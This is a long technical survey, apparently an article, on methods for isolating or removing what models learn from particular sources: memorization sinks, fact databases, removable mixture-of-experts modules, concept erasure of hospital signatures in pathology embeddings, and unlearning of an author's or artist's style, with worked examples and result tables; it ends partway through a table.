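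The design failed in two ways. Validation loss was much worse than with ordinary training, even with every neuron switched on. The design also prevented the general neurons from learning any vocabulary, grammar or plot from the repeated stories.

Switching off the reserved neurons then made validation loss worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. The masking controlled which neurons each story could update, but all of them still contributed to every prediction. Suppose the right output for an ordinary story is 10, and the reserved neurons add 2. The general neurons learn to supply the other 8, so deleting the reserved neurons leaves the output at 8. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. They prove that in a simple linear network, the general neurons end up different from those of a model that never saw the memorized example.

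### How Memorization Sinks work

Their second design, Memorization Sinks, trains the general neurons on every story. In the main small-scale experiment, these shared neurons make up 70% of each MLP and are active for all text. The other 30% form a pool of "sink" neurons.

Before training, the software gives each document an identifier, which in the larger experiments is a hash of the document's tokens. The identifier determines which sink neurons, typically 30% of them, are active when the model trains on that document. An MLP with 4,096 neurons would have about 1,230 sinks, and each document would use about 370 of them. There are far fewer sinks than documents, so different documents use overlapping sets of sinks, but a repeated document gets the same set every time.

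During training, a document changes both the shared neurons and its own sinks, but they retain different things because of the other documents seen between repetitions. If Harrow's novel is repeated after 1,000 other documents, all 1,000 have changed the shared neurons and partly overwritten what was specific to the novel. Each of the novel's sinks has been active for only about 300 of those documents, so it retains more of what was specific to the novel. General patterns survive in the shared neurons because other documents keep reinforcing them. When the novel is repeated, its sinks already predict much of the text, which leaves less for the shared neurons to learn from it.

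After training, the developer switches off every sink. This does less harm than switching off the reserved neurons did, because the active sinks changed from one document to the next, so the shared neurons could not come to rely on any particular set.

### Results for Memorization Sinks

On TinyStories, the model without its sinks had about the same validation loss as an ordinary model, and a lower validation loss than a model that never saw the repeated stories. On the repeated stories themselves, the ordinary model's loss was close to zero. The loss of the model without its sinks was roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so the shared neurons still stored some of the memorized text.

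Ghosal and colleagues then trained a 360-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2 billion. Most of the data was general text, but it also included 5,000 TinyStories documents, which were repeated to stand in for a rare domain that the developer wants the model to learn well. At both sizes, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Validation loss on TinyStories stayed close to that of ordinary training with repetition, and was comparable to or lower than that of training on each story only once.

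Closing half the gap in loss between memorized and new stories can still leave the memorized ones easy to detect. Suppose the loss per token is 2 on new stories and 1 on memorized ones, and the method raises the second figure to 1.5. The model then has only an e^(−75) chance of reciting a 50-token memorized passage. But that is still e^25, or about 70 billion, times the probability of a typical unseen passage of the same length, so membership inference could easily succeed. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could extract the text with carefully chosen prompts.

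The method also depends on recognising repeated text. In the small TinyStories experiment, it still worked when a repeated story had a 10% chance of getting the wrong identifier each time it appeared, but not when the chance was 50%. A reissue of Harrow's novel with one changed word would have a different hash and activate different sinks. If the training data contained many such editions, the text could build up in the shared neurons. Deduplication software could group the editions under one identifier, but this would add a processing step.

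All these results concern exact text. If thirty reviews reveal the murderer, each review has its own identifier, so the fact would probably be stored in the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that identifiers for a topic or a data source could isolate larger units. Giving each author an identifier might put some of Harrow's style into one set of sinks. This would be simpler than unlearning an author after training, but Ghosal and colleagues did not try it.

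### Moving facts to a database

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) separate facts from the model by storing them in a database. They had a language model mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. Each fact has the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. They stored each fact in the database and inserted a lookup into the training text just before the value appeared.

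The training loss leaves out the values that the database returns, much as goldfish loss leaves out some tokens. The model therefore learns to write the query "Napoleon, birth date" but gets no direct training in producing the answer. The sentence then repeats the date, which the model can copy from the lookup result. When the finished model runs, the software pauses it after each query, fetches the value and lets it continue.

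The table gives results for models with 382 million parameters. FactScore is the share of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes factual sentences.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained with lookups, database on | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Trained with lookups, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

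On five tests of language understanding, the lookup models did about as well as ordinary ones, so moving facts into a database did not harm that ability. But with the database switched off, the model still scored 74% as high as the ordinary model on T-REx and 91% as high on FactScore, where the ordinary model's own score was low. Some of its correct answers may be guesses, since a person with a French name probably speaks French, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model itself still holds some of the knowledge.

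Deletion looked cleaner in a test with invented facts. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on questions about 200 fictional authors and then deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one trained without those facts, and performance on everything else was unchanged. A leading unlearning method, which changes the model's weights, somewhat reduced general performance. The fictional authors are an easy case because the model could not have learned about them from other text.

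For the harbourmaster novel, the database could hold an entry naming the sister as the murderer, and deleting that entry would stop the model from looking this up. But the training loss still includes most of the novel's other words, so the model could memorize whole sentences. Harrow's clipped dialogue also does not fit the form of an entity, a relation and a value, and Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to facts of that form.

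### A removable expert for each data owner

FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute for AI, separates whole datasets. Each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe how data owners can each train an expert without sharing their data.

Each data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. The owner copies the model's MLPs and trains only this copy, called an expert, and a matching part of the router. The owner trains the new expert alongside the frozen public one so that the two work together. The developer then combines all the experts into one model and can withdraw a dataset by removing its expert.

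This gives a stronger guarantee than Memorization Sinks can, because the removed data never changed the weights of the public model or the other experts. The guarantee is slightly weaker if the developer takes the optional last step of retraining the router on public text chosen for its resemblance to the owners' data, because a faint indirect influence could remain. The guarantee also does not cover copies of the removed text in the public data or in another owner's data.

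Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, with datasets such as news, creative writing, code and mathematics. When they removed the news expert, the quality of generated news fell, but performance on unrelated tasks was largely unchanged. If every owner withdrew, scores would fall to those of the public model.

| Test | Public model alone | FlexOlmo with all experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
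| Code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Poem writing | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| General multiple-choice questions | 68.7 | 70.8 |

News writing depends little on the owners' data because the public model is already good at it, but most of the ability in mathematics and code comes from the experts. An expert contains everything learned from its dataset, including general skill, so removing the only expert for a category also removes most of the model's competence in that category. The loss would be smaller if several owners had contributed similar data, but each of the seven datasets covered a different domain.

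An expert can leak the data it was trained on while it remains in the model. Shi and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten attempts came close to the original continuation. The extraction rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had not seen the documents, 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data alone, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included.

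In principle, a developer could train one expert for each of the 50 detective writers. Removing Harrow's expert would remove the exact text, the facts and the style together, and the model could still use the other 49 to write detective fiction. But each FlexOlmo expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, while Harrow's ten novels contain about 1 million. Shi and colleagues did not test experts trained on so little text.

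## Erasing source labels from a model's internal representations

FlexOlmo removes a source by deleting the weights trained on it. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and edit the model's activations so that they no longer reveal where an input came from. Digital pathology is a good test case because tissue slides are often labelled with both the tumour type (the category) and the hospital that supplied them (the source).

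Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and scan them. A pathology foundation model, a large network trained on many unlabelled slides, turns each small patch of a scan into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers train small classifiers on the embeddings to make diagnoses. Hospitals differ in their stains, scanners and methods of preparing tissue, and these differences can leave a recognizable pattern in the embeddings.

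### What a probe for the hospital detects

Researchers look for this signature by training a probe on embeddings labelled by hospital and testing it on slides from other patients. A linear probe scores each hospital with a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and predicts the one with the highest score.

As with Harrow's prose, a probe can succeed even if the model never trained on the source. *Biased data, biased AI* describes a test on slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Accuracy was 86% with a network of the same design trained to recognise cancer types in the same slide collection, so learning the category made the institution's signature easier to detect.

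Erasing the hospital label therefore suppresses the model's ability to identify the source hospital, which is closer to suppressing style than to suppressing exact text or facts. It does not remove everything the model learned from that hospital's data.

### How linear erasure works

Concept erasure, which researchers also use to remove artists from image generators, here means removing a label from embeddings. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to do this for linear probes. A linear probe's average score over a hospital's slides equals its score for that hospital's average embedding. If every hospital has the same average embedding, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the embedding and always gives the same answer. Belrose and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds, and that both conditions are equivalent to

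Cov(X, Z) = 0

where X is the embedding and Z the hospital label. In other words, no number in the embedding is higher on average at one hospital than at another.

Replacing every embedding with zeros would meet this condition but destroy the diagnosis too. LEACE makes the smallest edit that meets it, measured by the average squared change to the embeddings:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that covaries with the hospital, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original embedding leaves no linear trace of the hospital. With two hospitals, the edit removes only one direction.

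Later layers of a network are nonlinear and might recover the label from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to every layer in turn when they erased part-of-speech information from language models.

### An example with two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, supply slides of two breast cancers, ductal and lobular. A model turns each slide into an embedding of two numbers, a tumour reading and a hospital reading. The tumour reading averages +1 for ductal slides and −1 for lobular ones, and the hospital reading averages +1 for North and −1 for South. Both readings contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that uses only the tumour reading makes the right diagnosis about 98% of the time.

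If half the slides of each type come from each hospital, the tumour reading does not covary with the hospital. LEACE then removes the hospital reading and leaves the tumour reading unchanged, so accuracy stays at 98%.

Now suppose that 90% of ductal slides come from North and 90% of lobular slides from South. The tumour reading now predicts the hospital too, so removing the hospital reading is not enough. The covariance between tumour type and hospital is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and LEACE leaves only this combination:

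tumour reading − 0.8 × hospital reading

| Tumour and hospital | Share of slides | Average tumour reading | Average after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal, North | 45% | +1 | +0.2 |
| Ductal, South | 5% | +1 | +1.8 |
| Lobular, North | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Lobular, South | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

Each hospital's slides now average zero, as the condition requires. But the gap between the two common groups has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, and the best possible classifier makes the right diagnosis only 66% of the time.

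He, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If a linear classifier separates the tumour types equally well within each hospital, erasure multiplies the gap between the common groups by 1 − β, where β is the difference between the hospitals' shares of ductal slides (0.8 in the example). If each hospital supplied only one tumour type, β would be 1 and the gap would disappear. Similarly, if Harrow had written most of the locked-room novels in a language model's training data, erasing Harrow's label could also erase much of what marks a locked-room plot.

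He and colleagues tested their prediction on 85 pairs of facial attributes in photographs, and the predicted losses tracked the measured ones. They also propose a variant of LEACE that removes only the differences between sources within each category. In the example, it would keep the whole tumour reading, and accuracy would stay at 98%. A probe could still identify the hospital about 88% of the time by inferring it from the tumour type, but so could anyone who knew the diagnosis and where each cancer usually came from. The fairer test of source specificity is whether a probe can distinguish the hospitals among slides of the same tumour type.

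### How strongly pathology models encode the hospital

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues trained networks to identify which institution had supplied each slide in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection (*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, 2021). Across six cancers, the AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the institutions' patients probably explain little of the networks' success. They then tried stain normalization, which shifts the colours of every slide towards a common standard, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every version of the method.

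Training pathology foundation models on slides from many laboratories has not solved the problem. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten such models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five institutions. A linear classifier using embeddings from Phikon-v2 identified the institution 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. With embeddings from UNI, the figures were 95.6% and 71.3%.

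De Jong and colleagues also looked at the 50 most similar embeddings for each patch. Their robustness index divides the number that share the patch's cancer type by the number that share its institution. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. In the other nine models, a patch's nearest neighbours were more likely to share its institution than its cancer type.

The signature is also consistent across datasets. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise five scanners in one set of colorectal cancer slides and tested it on another. Accuracy was between 98.6% and 100% for the eight foundation models.

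### When the hospital becomes a shortcut

A hospital signature does little harm if the diagnostic classifier ignores it. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers ignore it, using lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals. They trained each linear classifier on 30,000 patches to distinguish tumour from normal tissue, and varied how strongly the diagnosis correlated with the hospital. In the balanced version, each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. In the most extreme version, one supplied all the tumour patches and the other all the normal ones. The test set reversed that extreme pairing.

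With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%. With the most unbalanced version, it fell below 50%, worse than guessing, because the classifiers were relying on which hospital the data came from. Stain normalization raised accuracy in the unbalanced versions, but accuracy in the most unbalanced one was still worse than guessing.

Shortcuts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Howard and colleagues tested 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features in two ways. The usual test put slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, while a stricter one kept each hospital's slides in a single set. Of the 56 features the networks could predict in the usual test, 51 became harder to predict in the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable. For breast cancer patients' genetic ancestry, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to chance. The networks distinguished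 ductal from lobular cancer, a difference pathologists can see under a microscope, about equally well in both tests.

So not all the accuracy that disappears with the hospital signal is a real loss. A network that predicted ancestry only by recognising the hospital had not learned to detect ancestry in tissue. But Howard and colleagues caution that the stricter test can also hide a true biological association that occurs at only one hospital.

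### Correcting embeddings after training

ComBat, a standard statistical correction, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the embeddings and reverses both effects while trying to preserve biological differences. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues tested it in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) with six foundation models, two kinds of slide classifier and four cancer datasets. They raised the correlation between diagnosis and hospital in the training data from zero to the maximum in five steps, then averaged accuracy over the whole range. In the test slides, diagnosis and hospital were uncorrelated.

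ComBat lowered the score in 34 of the 48 combinations and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the dataset. The largest gain was 7.8 points, on lymph-node slides. On one set of breast cancer slides, ComBat lowered 11 of 12 scores, by as much as 8.5 points. The largest drops there were for CONCH and KEEP, two models that had already performed well despite the correlation. When a classifier makes little use of which hospital a slide came from, correction can't help much and may remove useful information.

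These test slides came from the same two hospitals as the training slides, so the results do not show how ComBat affects diagnosis at other hospitals.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training erases source labels as the network learns. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the usual method, and Zhang and Luber (2025) applied it to pathology in *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*. They kept each foundation model fixed and trained a small adapter network to transform its embeddings. One classifier predicted the tumour type from the adapter's output, and another predicted the hospital.

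The hospital classifier trains in the ordinary way, but the software reverses the sign of the gradient it sends back to the adapter. The adapter therefore changes in the direction that makes the hospital harder to identify. In effect, it tries to lower

L_tumour − λ × L_hospital

where each L is the loss of one classifier and λ controls how strongly training suppresses the hospital.

The main experiment used breast cancer patches from four hospitals. The table gives AUCs for UNI embeddings. Canonical correlation analysis is a statistical method for aligning the hospitals' embeddings with one another.

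| Method | Hospital | Tumour type |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Colour distortion | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.450 | 0.470 |
| Adversarial training | 0.579 | 0.961 |

Canonical correlation analysis made both the hospital and the diagnosis unreadable from the representations, while adversarial training suppressed hospital information with little harm to diagnosis. Adversarial training worked less well on Phikon-v2, where the AUC for predicting the hospital fell only from 0.992 to 0.763. Raising λ to 5 harmed diagnosis.

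The test favoured the method in two ways. Zhang and Luber tried to balance the hospitals and tumour types, and erasure should reduce diagnostic accuracy least when the two are balanced. They also kept only patches that another model had classified correctly with high confidence, so the diagnoses were easy.

It is also unclear how thoroughly the method removed the hospital signal. Zhang and Luber do not describe training a fresh hospital classifier on the finished embeddings, so the adapter may have learned to prevent one classifier from identifying the hospital while leaving a signal that another could use. For one foundation model, the hospital AUC was exactly 0.5 in all five rounds of testing, which could mean that the hospital classifier had stopped working.

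There is little evidence on how the method performs at unseen hospitals. Zhang and Luber claim in their abstract that it is particularly beneficial there, but their tables include no test in which they left a whole hospital out of training. In a later version of the work, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) again reports that the method maintained or improved diagnosis, particularly outside the training domain.

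### Scanning the same tissue more than once

Henriksen and colleagues provide better evidence that suppressing source information can improve predictions on new data. They trained their classifiers on tissue sections scanned on several machines and added two loss terms. The first made the classifier's internal features more similar for the same tissue on different scanners and less similar for different patients. The second penalized differences between the final predictions for the same tissue across scanners.

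This design avoids the problem in the two-hospital example. Every scanner images the same tumours, so the classifier can learn to ignore differences between scanners without losing information about the tumours. The equivalent for fiction would be a collection in which many authors had written the same plots.

The researchers tested the resulting classifiers on patients from other datasets. Predictions of survival after colorectal cancer became much more consistent across scanners and laboratories, with similar or better accuracy. Predictions of whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes became more accurate with all eight foundation models. With Virchow2, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and classifications of different slides from the same patient agreed 97% of the time, up from 83%.

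Increasing the weight of the added terms improved accuracy up to a point, beyond which predictions kept getting more consistent but became less accurate. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the model and task, so a developer would need separate data to choose it.

Researchers can also fine-tune the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this raised a measure of robustness across hospitals for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. Neighbouring embeddings became less likely to share a tumour class in The Cancer Genome Atlas, but this change was small compared with the gain in robustness.

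### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

LEACE guarantees only that linear probes fail, and only on the data used to fit the edit. On new slides, the estimated averages will be slightly wrong, so a linear probe may detect a remaining difference between the hospitals. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that non-linear probes can succeed even on the original data. In the two-hospital example, the values after erasure cluster around −1.8 (North), −0.2 (South), 0.2 (North) and 1.8 (South). No single cut-off separates the hospitals well, but a classifier with several cut-offs could identify the hospital almost every time if the noise were small.

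Some methods also target non-linear traces of the source. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes one that matches the whole distribution of embeddings across groups, not only their averages. It can reduce the accuracy of non-linear probes to near chance, but the group label becomes harder to recover only as the method discards more dimensions, which may also contain useful information.

Even if a probe can't predict the hospital from an embedding better than chance, the embedding can still identify the hospital once the diagnosis is known. Suppose an embedding contains a single number, which is 1 for ductal slides from North and lobular slides from South, and 0 for the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, the number alone doesn't help predict the hospital, but anyone who also knows the tumour type can identify the hospital every time.

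He and colleagues prove that linear erasure cannot avoid some such leakage when source and category are correlated. If the edited embeddings still contain a linear signal for the category, linear probes can still detect some information about the source, overall or within at least one category.

This kind of leakage appeared in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The diagnosis was a collapsed lung, and the label to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a probe for the tube did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, so the erasure appeared to have worked. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube.

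To check whether a hospital's signature remains after erasure, a developer should train new linear and non-linear probes on slides that weren't used to fit the eraser, and test the probes separately within each tumour type.

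## Removing one author's or artist's style from a trained model

LEACE hides a source's label from linear probes, but authors and artists who object to a model usually want it to stop imitating them. Suppose Harrow complains after a developer has trained a model on the 500 detective novels. Training a new model on the other 490 would solve the problem, but this is expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead. They aim to remove the effect of Harrow's ten novels, called the forget set, while keeping performance the same on the other 490, called the retain set.

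Researchers have tested removing artists' styles from image models for several years. Most removal tests on language models concern exact text or facts, and there is little evidence on prose style.

### Substituting generic predictions

Unlearning a text by reversing the loss, so that training penalizes the model for predicting the text correctly, can also damage the model's general language ability, because most words in a novel are predictable from ordinary English. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) point out in *Who's Harry Potter?* that penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mostly damage the model's understanding of how people introduce themselves.

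Their method, one of the first for language models, trains the model to predict the word that a model unfamiliar with the books would choose. They estimated these generic predictions in two ways. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books, see which words it now favoured, and lower the scores of those words:

v_generic = v_original − α × max(v_copy − v_original, 0)

Here v is a model's list of scores for every possible next token, and α controls the size of the correction. Suppose that for the prompt "The harbourmaster was killed by his", the original model gives "sister" a score of 8 and "brother" 6, while the copy gives them 11 and 6. With α = 1, the score for "sister" falls to 5, and "brother" becomes the generic prediction.

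The other way was to ask GPT-4 for names and phrases found only in the books, along with generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". This produced about 1,500 pairs. Eldan and Russinovich ran the model on the text with the replacements, recorded its predictions, and trained it to make the same predictions on the original text.

"Who's Harry Potter?" describes a method for making a model forget the Harry Potter books. Applying it to a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for pretraining. The edited model continued "Ron and Hermione went" with a trip to the park to play basketball, and its score on the HellaSwag benchmark fell only from 57.7% to 56.0%. When asked for a short story in the style of Harry Potter, it began with a dark and stormy night instead of a young wizard. But this is a single example of a change in style, and the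 method mainly targets names and the links between them, which are closer to facts than to style.

Later evaluations were less favourable. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested the edited model in 2024 and found that it answered questions about Harry Potter roughly as well as the original model but had lost some knowledge of related subjects.

### Negative Preference Optimization

Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) in 2024. It also makes the forget set less likely, but it eases off as the model's predictions move away from the original ones. The loss is

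L = (2/β) × E[log(1 + r^β)], where r = p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)

x is a prompt and y is the passage to forget. The model gave y probability p_old before unlearning and gives it p_new now. E is the average over the forget set, and β controls how soon the unlearning updates shrink.

Differentiating this loss gives the same gradient as the reversed loss, multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

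At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the two methods' updates are equally strong. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.18 when the passage has become 10¹⁰ times less likely, and to 0.02 when it has become 10²⁰ times less likely. For a passage of 400 tokens, even a factor of 10²⁰ means only that the probability of each token has fallen by about 11% on average. Updates from the reversed loss never weaken in this way, so they can go on damaging the model until its output is nonsense.

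Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes particular passages less likely, and developers usually add a term that penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the retain set. Neither part of this objective measures style, so only an experiment can show whether the author's style also becomes less likely in new writing.

### Measuring an author's style before and after unlearning

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, ran such an experiment with a scoring system they call PSALM. They took about three works by each of eleven Dutch authors from before 1900 and made roughly 500 pairs of a prompt and a passage of 200 to 800 tokens. Each prompt asked for a scene in the style of the author or work. Language models translated the passages into modern Dutch and English. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on all the pairs, separately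 for each language, and used NPO to unlearn about 130 of them. The forget set included every work by some authors and only certain books by others.

Another language model, GPT-5-nano, compared each answer with the original passage. Its evaluation of writing style covered vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical devices, organization and tone. A separate evaluation covered narrative voice, including point of view and the narrator's distance from the characters. The possible scores were 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, where 1 means identical or nearly identical. The table gives the average scores for style and voice.

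| Model | Forget set, English | Forget set, Dutch | Retain set, English | Retain set, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| After NPO | 0.25–0.35 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.83–0.86 |

The scores near 1 are weak evidence that the model had learned a style. At least nine in ten of its answers contained the original passage word for word, and any copy has the style of the original. After unlearning, the model produced no exact copies of the forget set. Most of the drop in score from 1 to about 0.3 could therefore have happened because the model stopped copying.

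The similarity that remains after unlearning is roughly 0.1 above the untouched model's in English and 0.2 above it in Dutch. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning leaves traces of style. That may be right, but the comparison has weaknesses. They describe the untouched model's prompts in one place as abstract themes and in another as the same prompts the other models received. If the prompts were more abstract, the untouched model would have scored lower for that reason alone. They also report that no unlearned model was statistically equivalent to the untouched one, but the table they cite compares unlearned models with fine-tuned ones on the retain set.

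The remaining similarity may also come from the period rather than the author. The unmodified English model already scored 0.18 on the forget set and 0.30 on the retain set, and Scharrenberg and Sun suggest that it already shared some features of late nineteenth-century prose. The unlearned model had also trained on about 350 retained passages from the same period and by the same translators. It could have learned long sentences and an intrusive narrator from these even if it kept nothing from the forgotten authors. The study did not include the right baseline, a model fine-tuned on the retained passages alone. An easier check would be to compare each answer with a passage by another of the eleven authors. If the scores were just as high, the judge would be detecting the period.

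Unlearning cut exact copying of retained passages from 100% to 55% in English and from 95% to 45% in Dutch, so its effect spread well beyond the forget set. But the retain-set scores measure how closely the model reproduces particular passages, not category competence. A developer who wanted general skill without imitation of anyone would not want a score of 0.85, because it would mean the model still reproduces those passages closely.

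The researchers tested the automated judge on 50 pairs of texts they had written to represent known levels of similarity. Its score was within 0.2 of the intended one in 237 of 250 trials. No literary scholars or lawyers checked its scores on the models' output. Scharrenberg and Sun also caution that larger models might memorize more and need stronger unlearning than their one-billion-parameter model.

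### Comparing text models with ones that never saw the source

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, so its results concern facts rather than style. For each forget set, it included the baseline that PSALM lacks, a model trained only on the retained questions.

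To compare the two models, they sampled answers from each and computed how likely both models found them:

FADE = E_retain[log(p_retain / p_unlearned)] + E_unlearned[log(p_unlearned / p_retain)]

The first average is over answers from the model that never saw the forgotten data, and the second is over answers from the unlearned model. The score is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability.

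None of the five unlearning methods tested came close to the score for two retain-only models trained with different random seeds. One question asked for the profession of an invented author's father. A retain-only model gave "professional videographer" a probability of about 30%, and also suggested a dermatologist and a massage therapist. The NPO model gave the videographer answer a probability of about 1 in 80 billion, and its most likely answers were rambling text about hairdressers and electricians. It had stopped giving the forgotten answer, but it did not behave like a model that had never learned it.

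The usual TOFU score can improve even when the model has plainly failed to forget. After the researchers used the reversed loss on 1% of the data, the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is best, but in the examples they print, the model still gave the original answers word for word. The score improved because it is calculated on paraphrased answers, while the training used the originals.

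### Redirecting an artist's name

Image generators offer a more direct target, because a user who wants an artist's style usually names the artist. Many erasure methods change what the name does. Concept Ablation, for example, trains the model to treat a prompt that names the artist like a neutral one. In simplified form, its loss is

L = ‖ε_new(z, "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh") − ε_old(z, "a painting of a harbour")‖²

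where z is a noisy picture, ε_old is the original model's estimate of the noise, and ε_new is the estimate of the model in training. When this loss is low, the first prompt produces an ordinary painting of a harbour. Another method, ESD, pushes the estimate away from the one that the artist's name would normally produce.

Other methods directly calculate new weights for the cross-attention layers, through which the words of a prompt influence the picture. The new weights give "Van Gogh" the same effect as a neutral word such as "art", while changing the effects of a list of other names as little as possible.

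A third approach leaves the weights alone and filters the signal while the model generates a picture. AdaVD records the vector t that the artist's name sends through a cross-attention layer. For each word vector v in a new prompt, it removes the part that points in the same direction:

v′ = v − g × (⟨t, v⟩ / ⟨t, t⟩) × t

The angle brackets denote the dot product, and g is a gate that is close to zero unless v resembles t.

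The trouble is that t also contains features that Van Gogh shares with other painters. CARE, which Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) describe in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, replaces t in the subtraction with a direction d that avoids them:

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The rows of B are the vectors for the M concepts to keep, I is the identity matrix, and γ controls how strongly the method protects those concepts. Like LEACE, the method uses covariance to limit what the edit removes.

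Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for painterly brushwork in general and one for something only Van Gogh does. Van Gogh's vector is (1, 1), and the retained painters, including Monet, all have (1, 0). With the gate fully open, AdaVD changes Van Gogh's vector to (0, 0) but also changes Monet's to (0.5, −0.5). With γ = 0.2, CARE keeps most of the shared brushwork and removes what is unique to Van Gogh, changing Van Gogh's vector to (0.81, −0.14) and Monet's to (0.97, −0.16).

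In a test on celebrities, removing one identity was less effective when the identities to be kept were related to it, because protecting them also protected the one being removed. Similarly, a developer who keeps the style of Harrow's closest imitator might also keep much of Harrow's.

### Results for single artists

UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with pictures in 50 styles, scores erasure with a separate style classifier. Target removal is the share of pictures requested in the erased style that the classifier assigns to another style. Retained accuracy is the share of pictures requested in the other styles that it classifies correctly. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the benchmark and then applied four methods to it. The table gives their results for Van Gogh, with FADE measured against a model trained without the Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso styles.

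| Model | Target removal | Retained accuracy | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 0% | 98% | 108.2 |
| Trained without the three styles | 99% | 93% | 1.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 66% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 72% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 94% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 51% | 149.2 |

EDiff and ESD removed the target style almost completely, but the classifier then failed to recognise about three in ten pictures in other styles. SalUn kept the other styles but left most of the target style in place. All four methods moved the model further from the model trained without that style.

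The pictures help explain the FADE scores. When Cho and colleagues prompted the models trained without Van Gogh for his style, the models produced a consistent but wrong one, with blues, browns and wavy backgrounds. EDiff and ESD produced pictures with no particular style. That might satisfy a developer who only wants to stop imitation, but the lack of style reveals that Van Gogh has been erased. The wavy backgrounds also suggest a flaw in the baseline. If these models started from Stable Diffusion, its original training data probably included real Van Goghs.

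CARE's results look much better. Upman and colleagues measured target removal with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, so a lower score for "Van Gogh" means less of his style remains. They measured the effect on other artists' styles with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures using features from an image-recognition network. A low FID means the edit changed those styles little. They took the figures for the earlier methods from the AdaVD paper.

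| Method | CLIP score, Van Gogh | FID, Picasso | FID, Monet | FID, Warhol | FID, Caravaggio |
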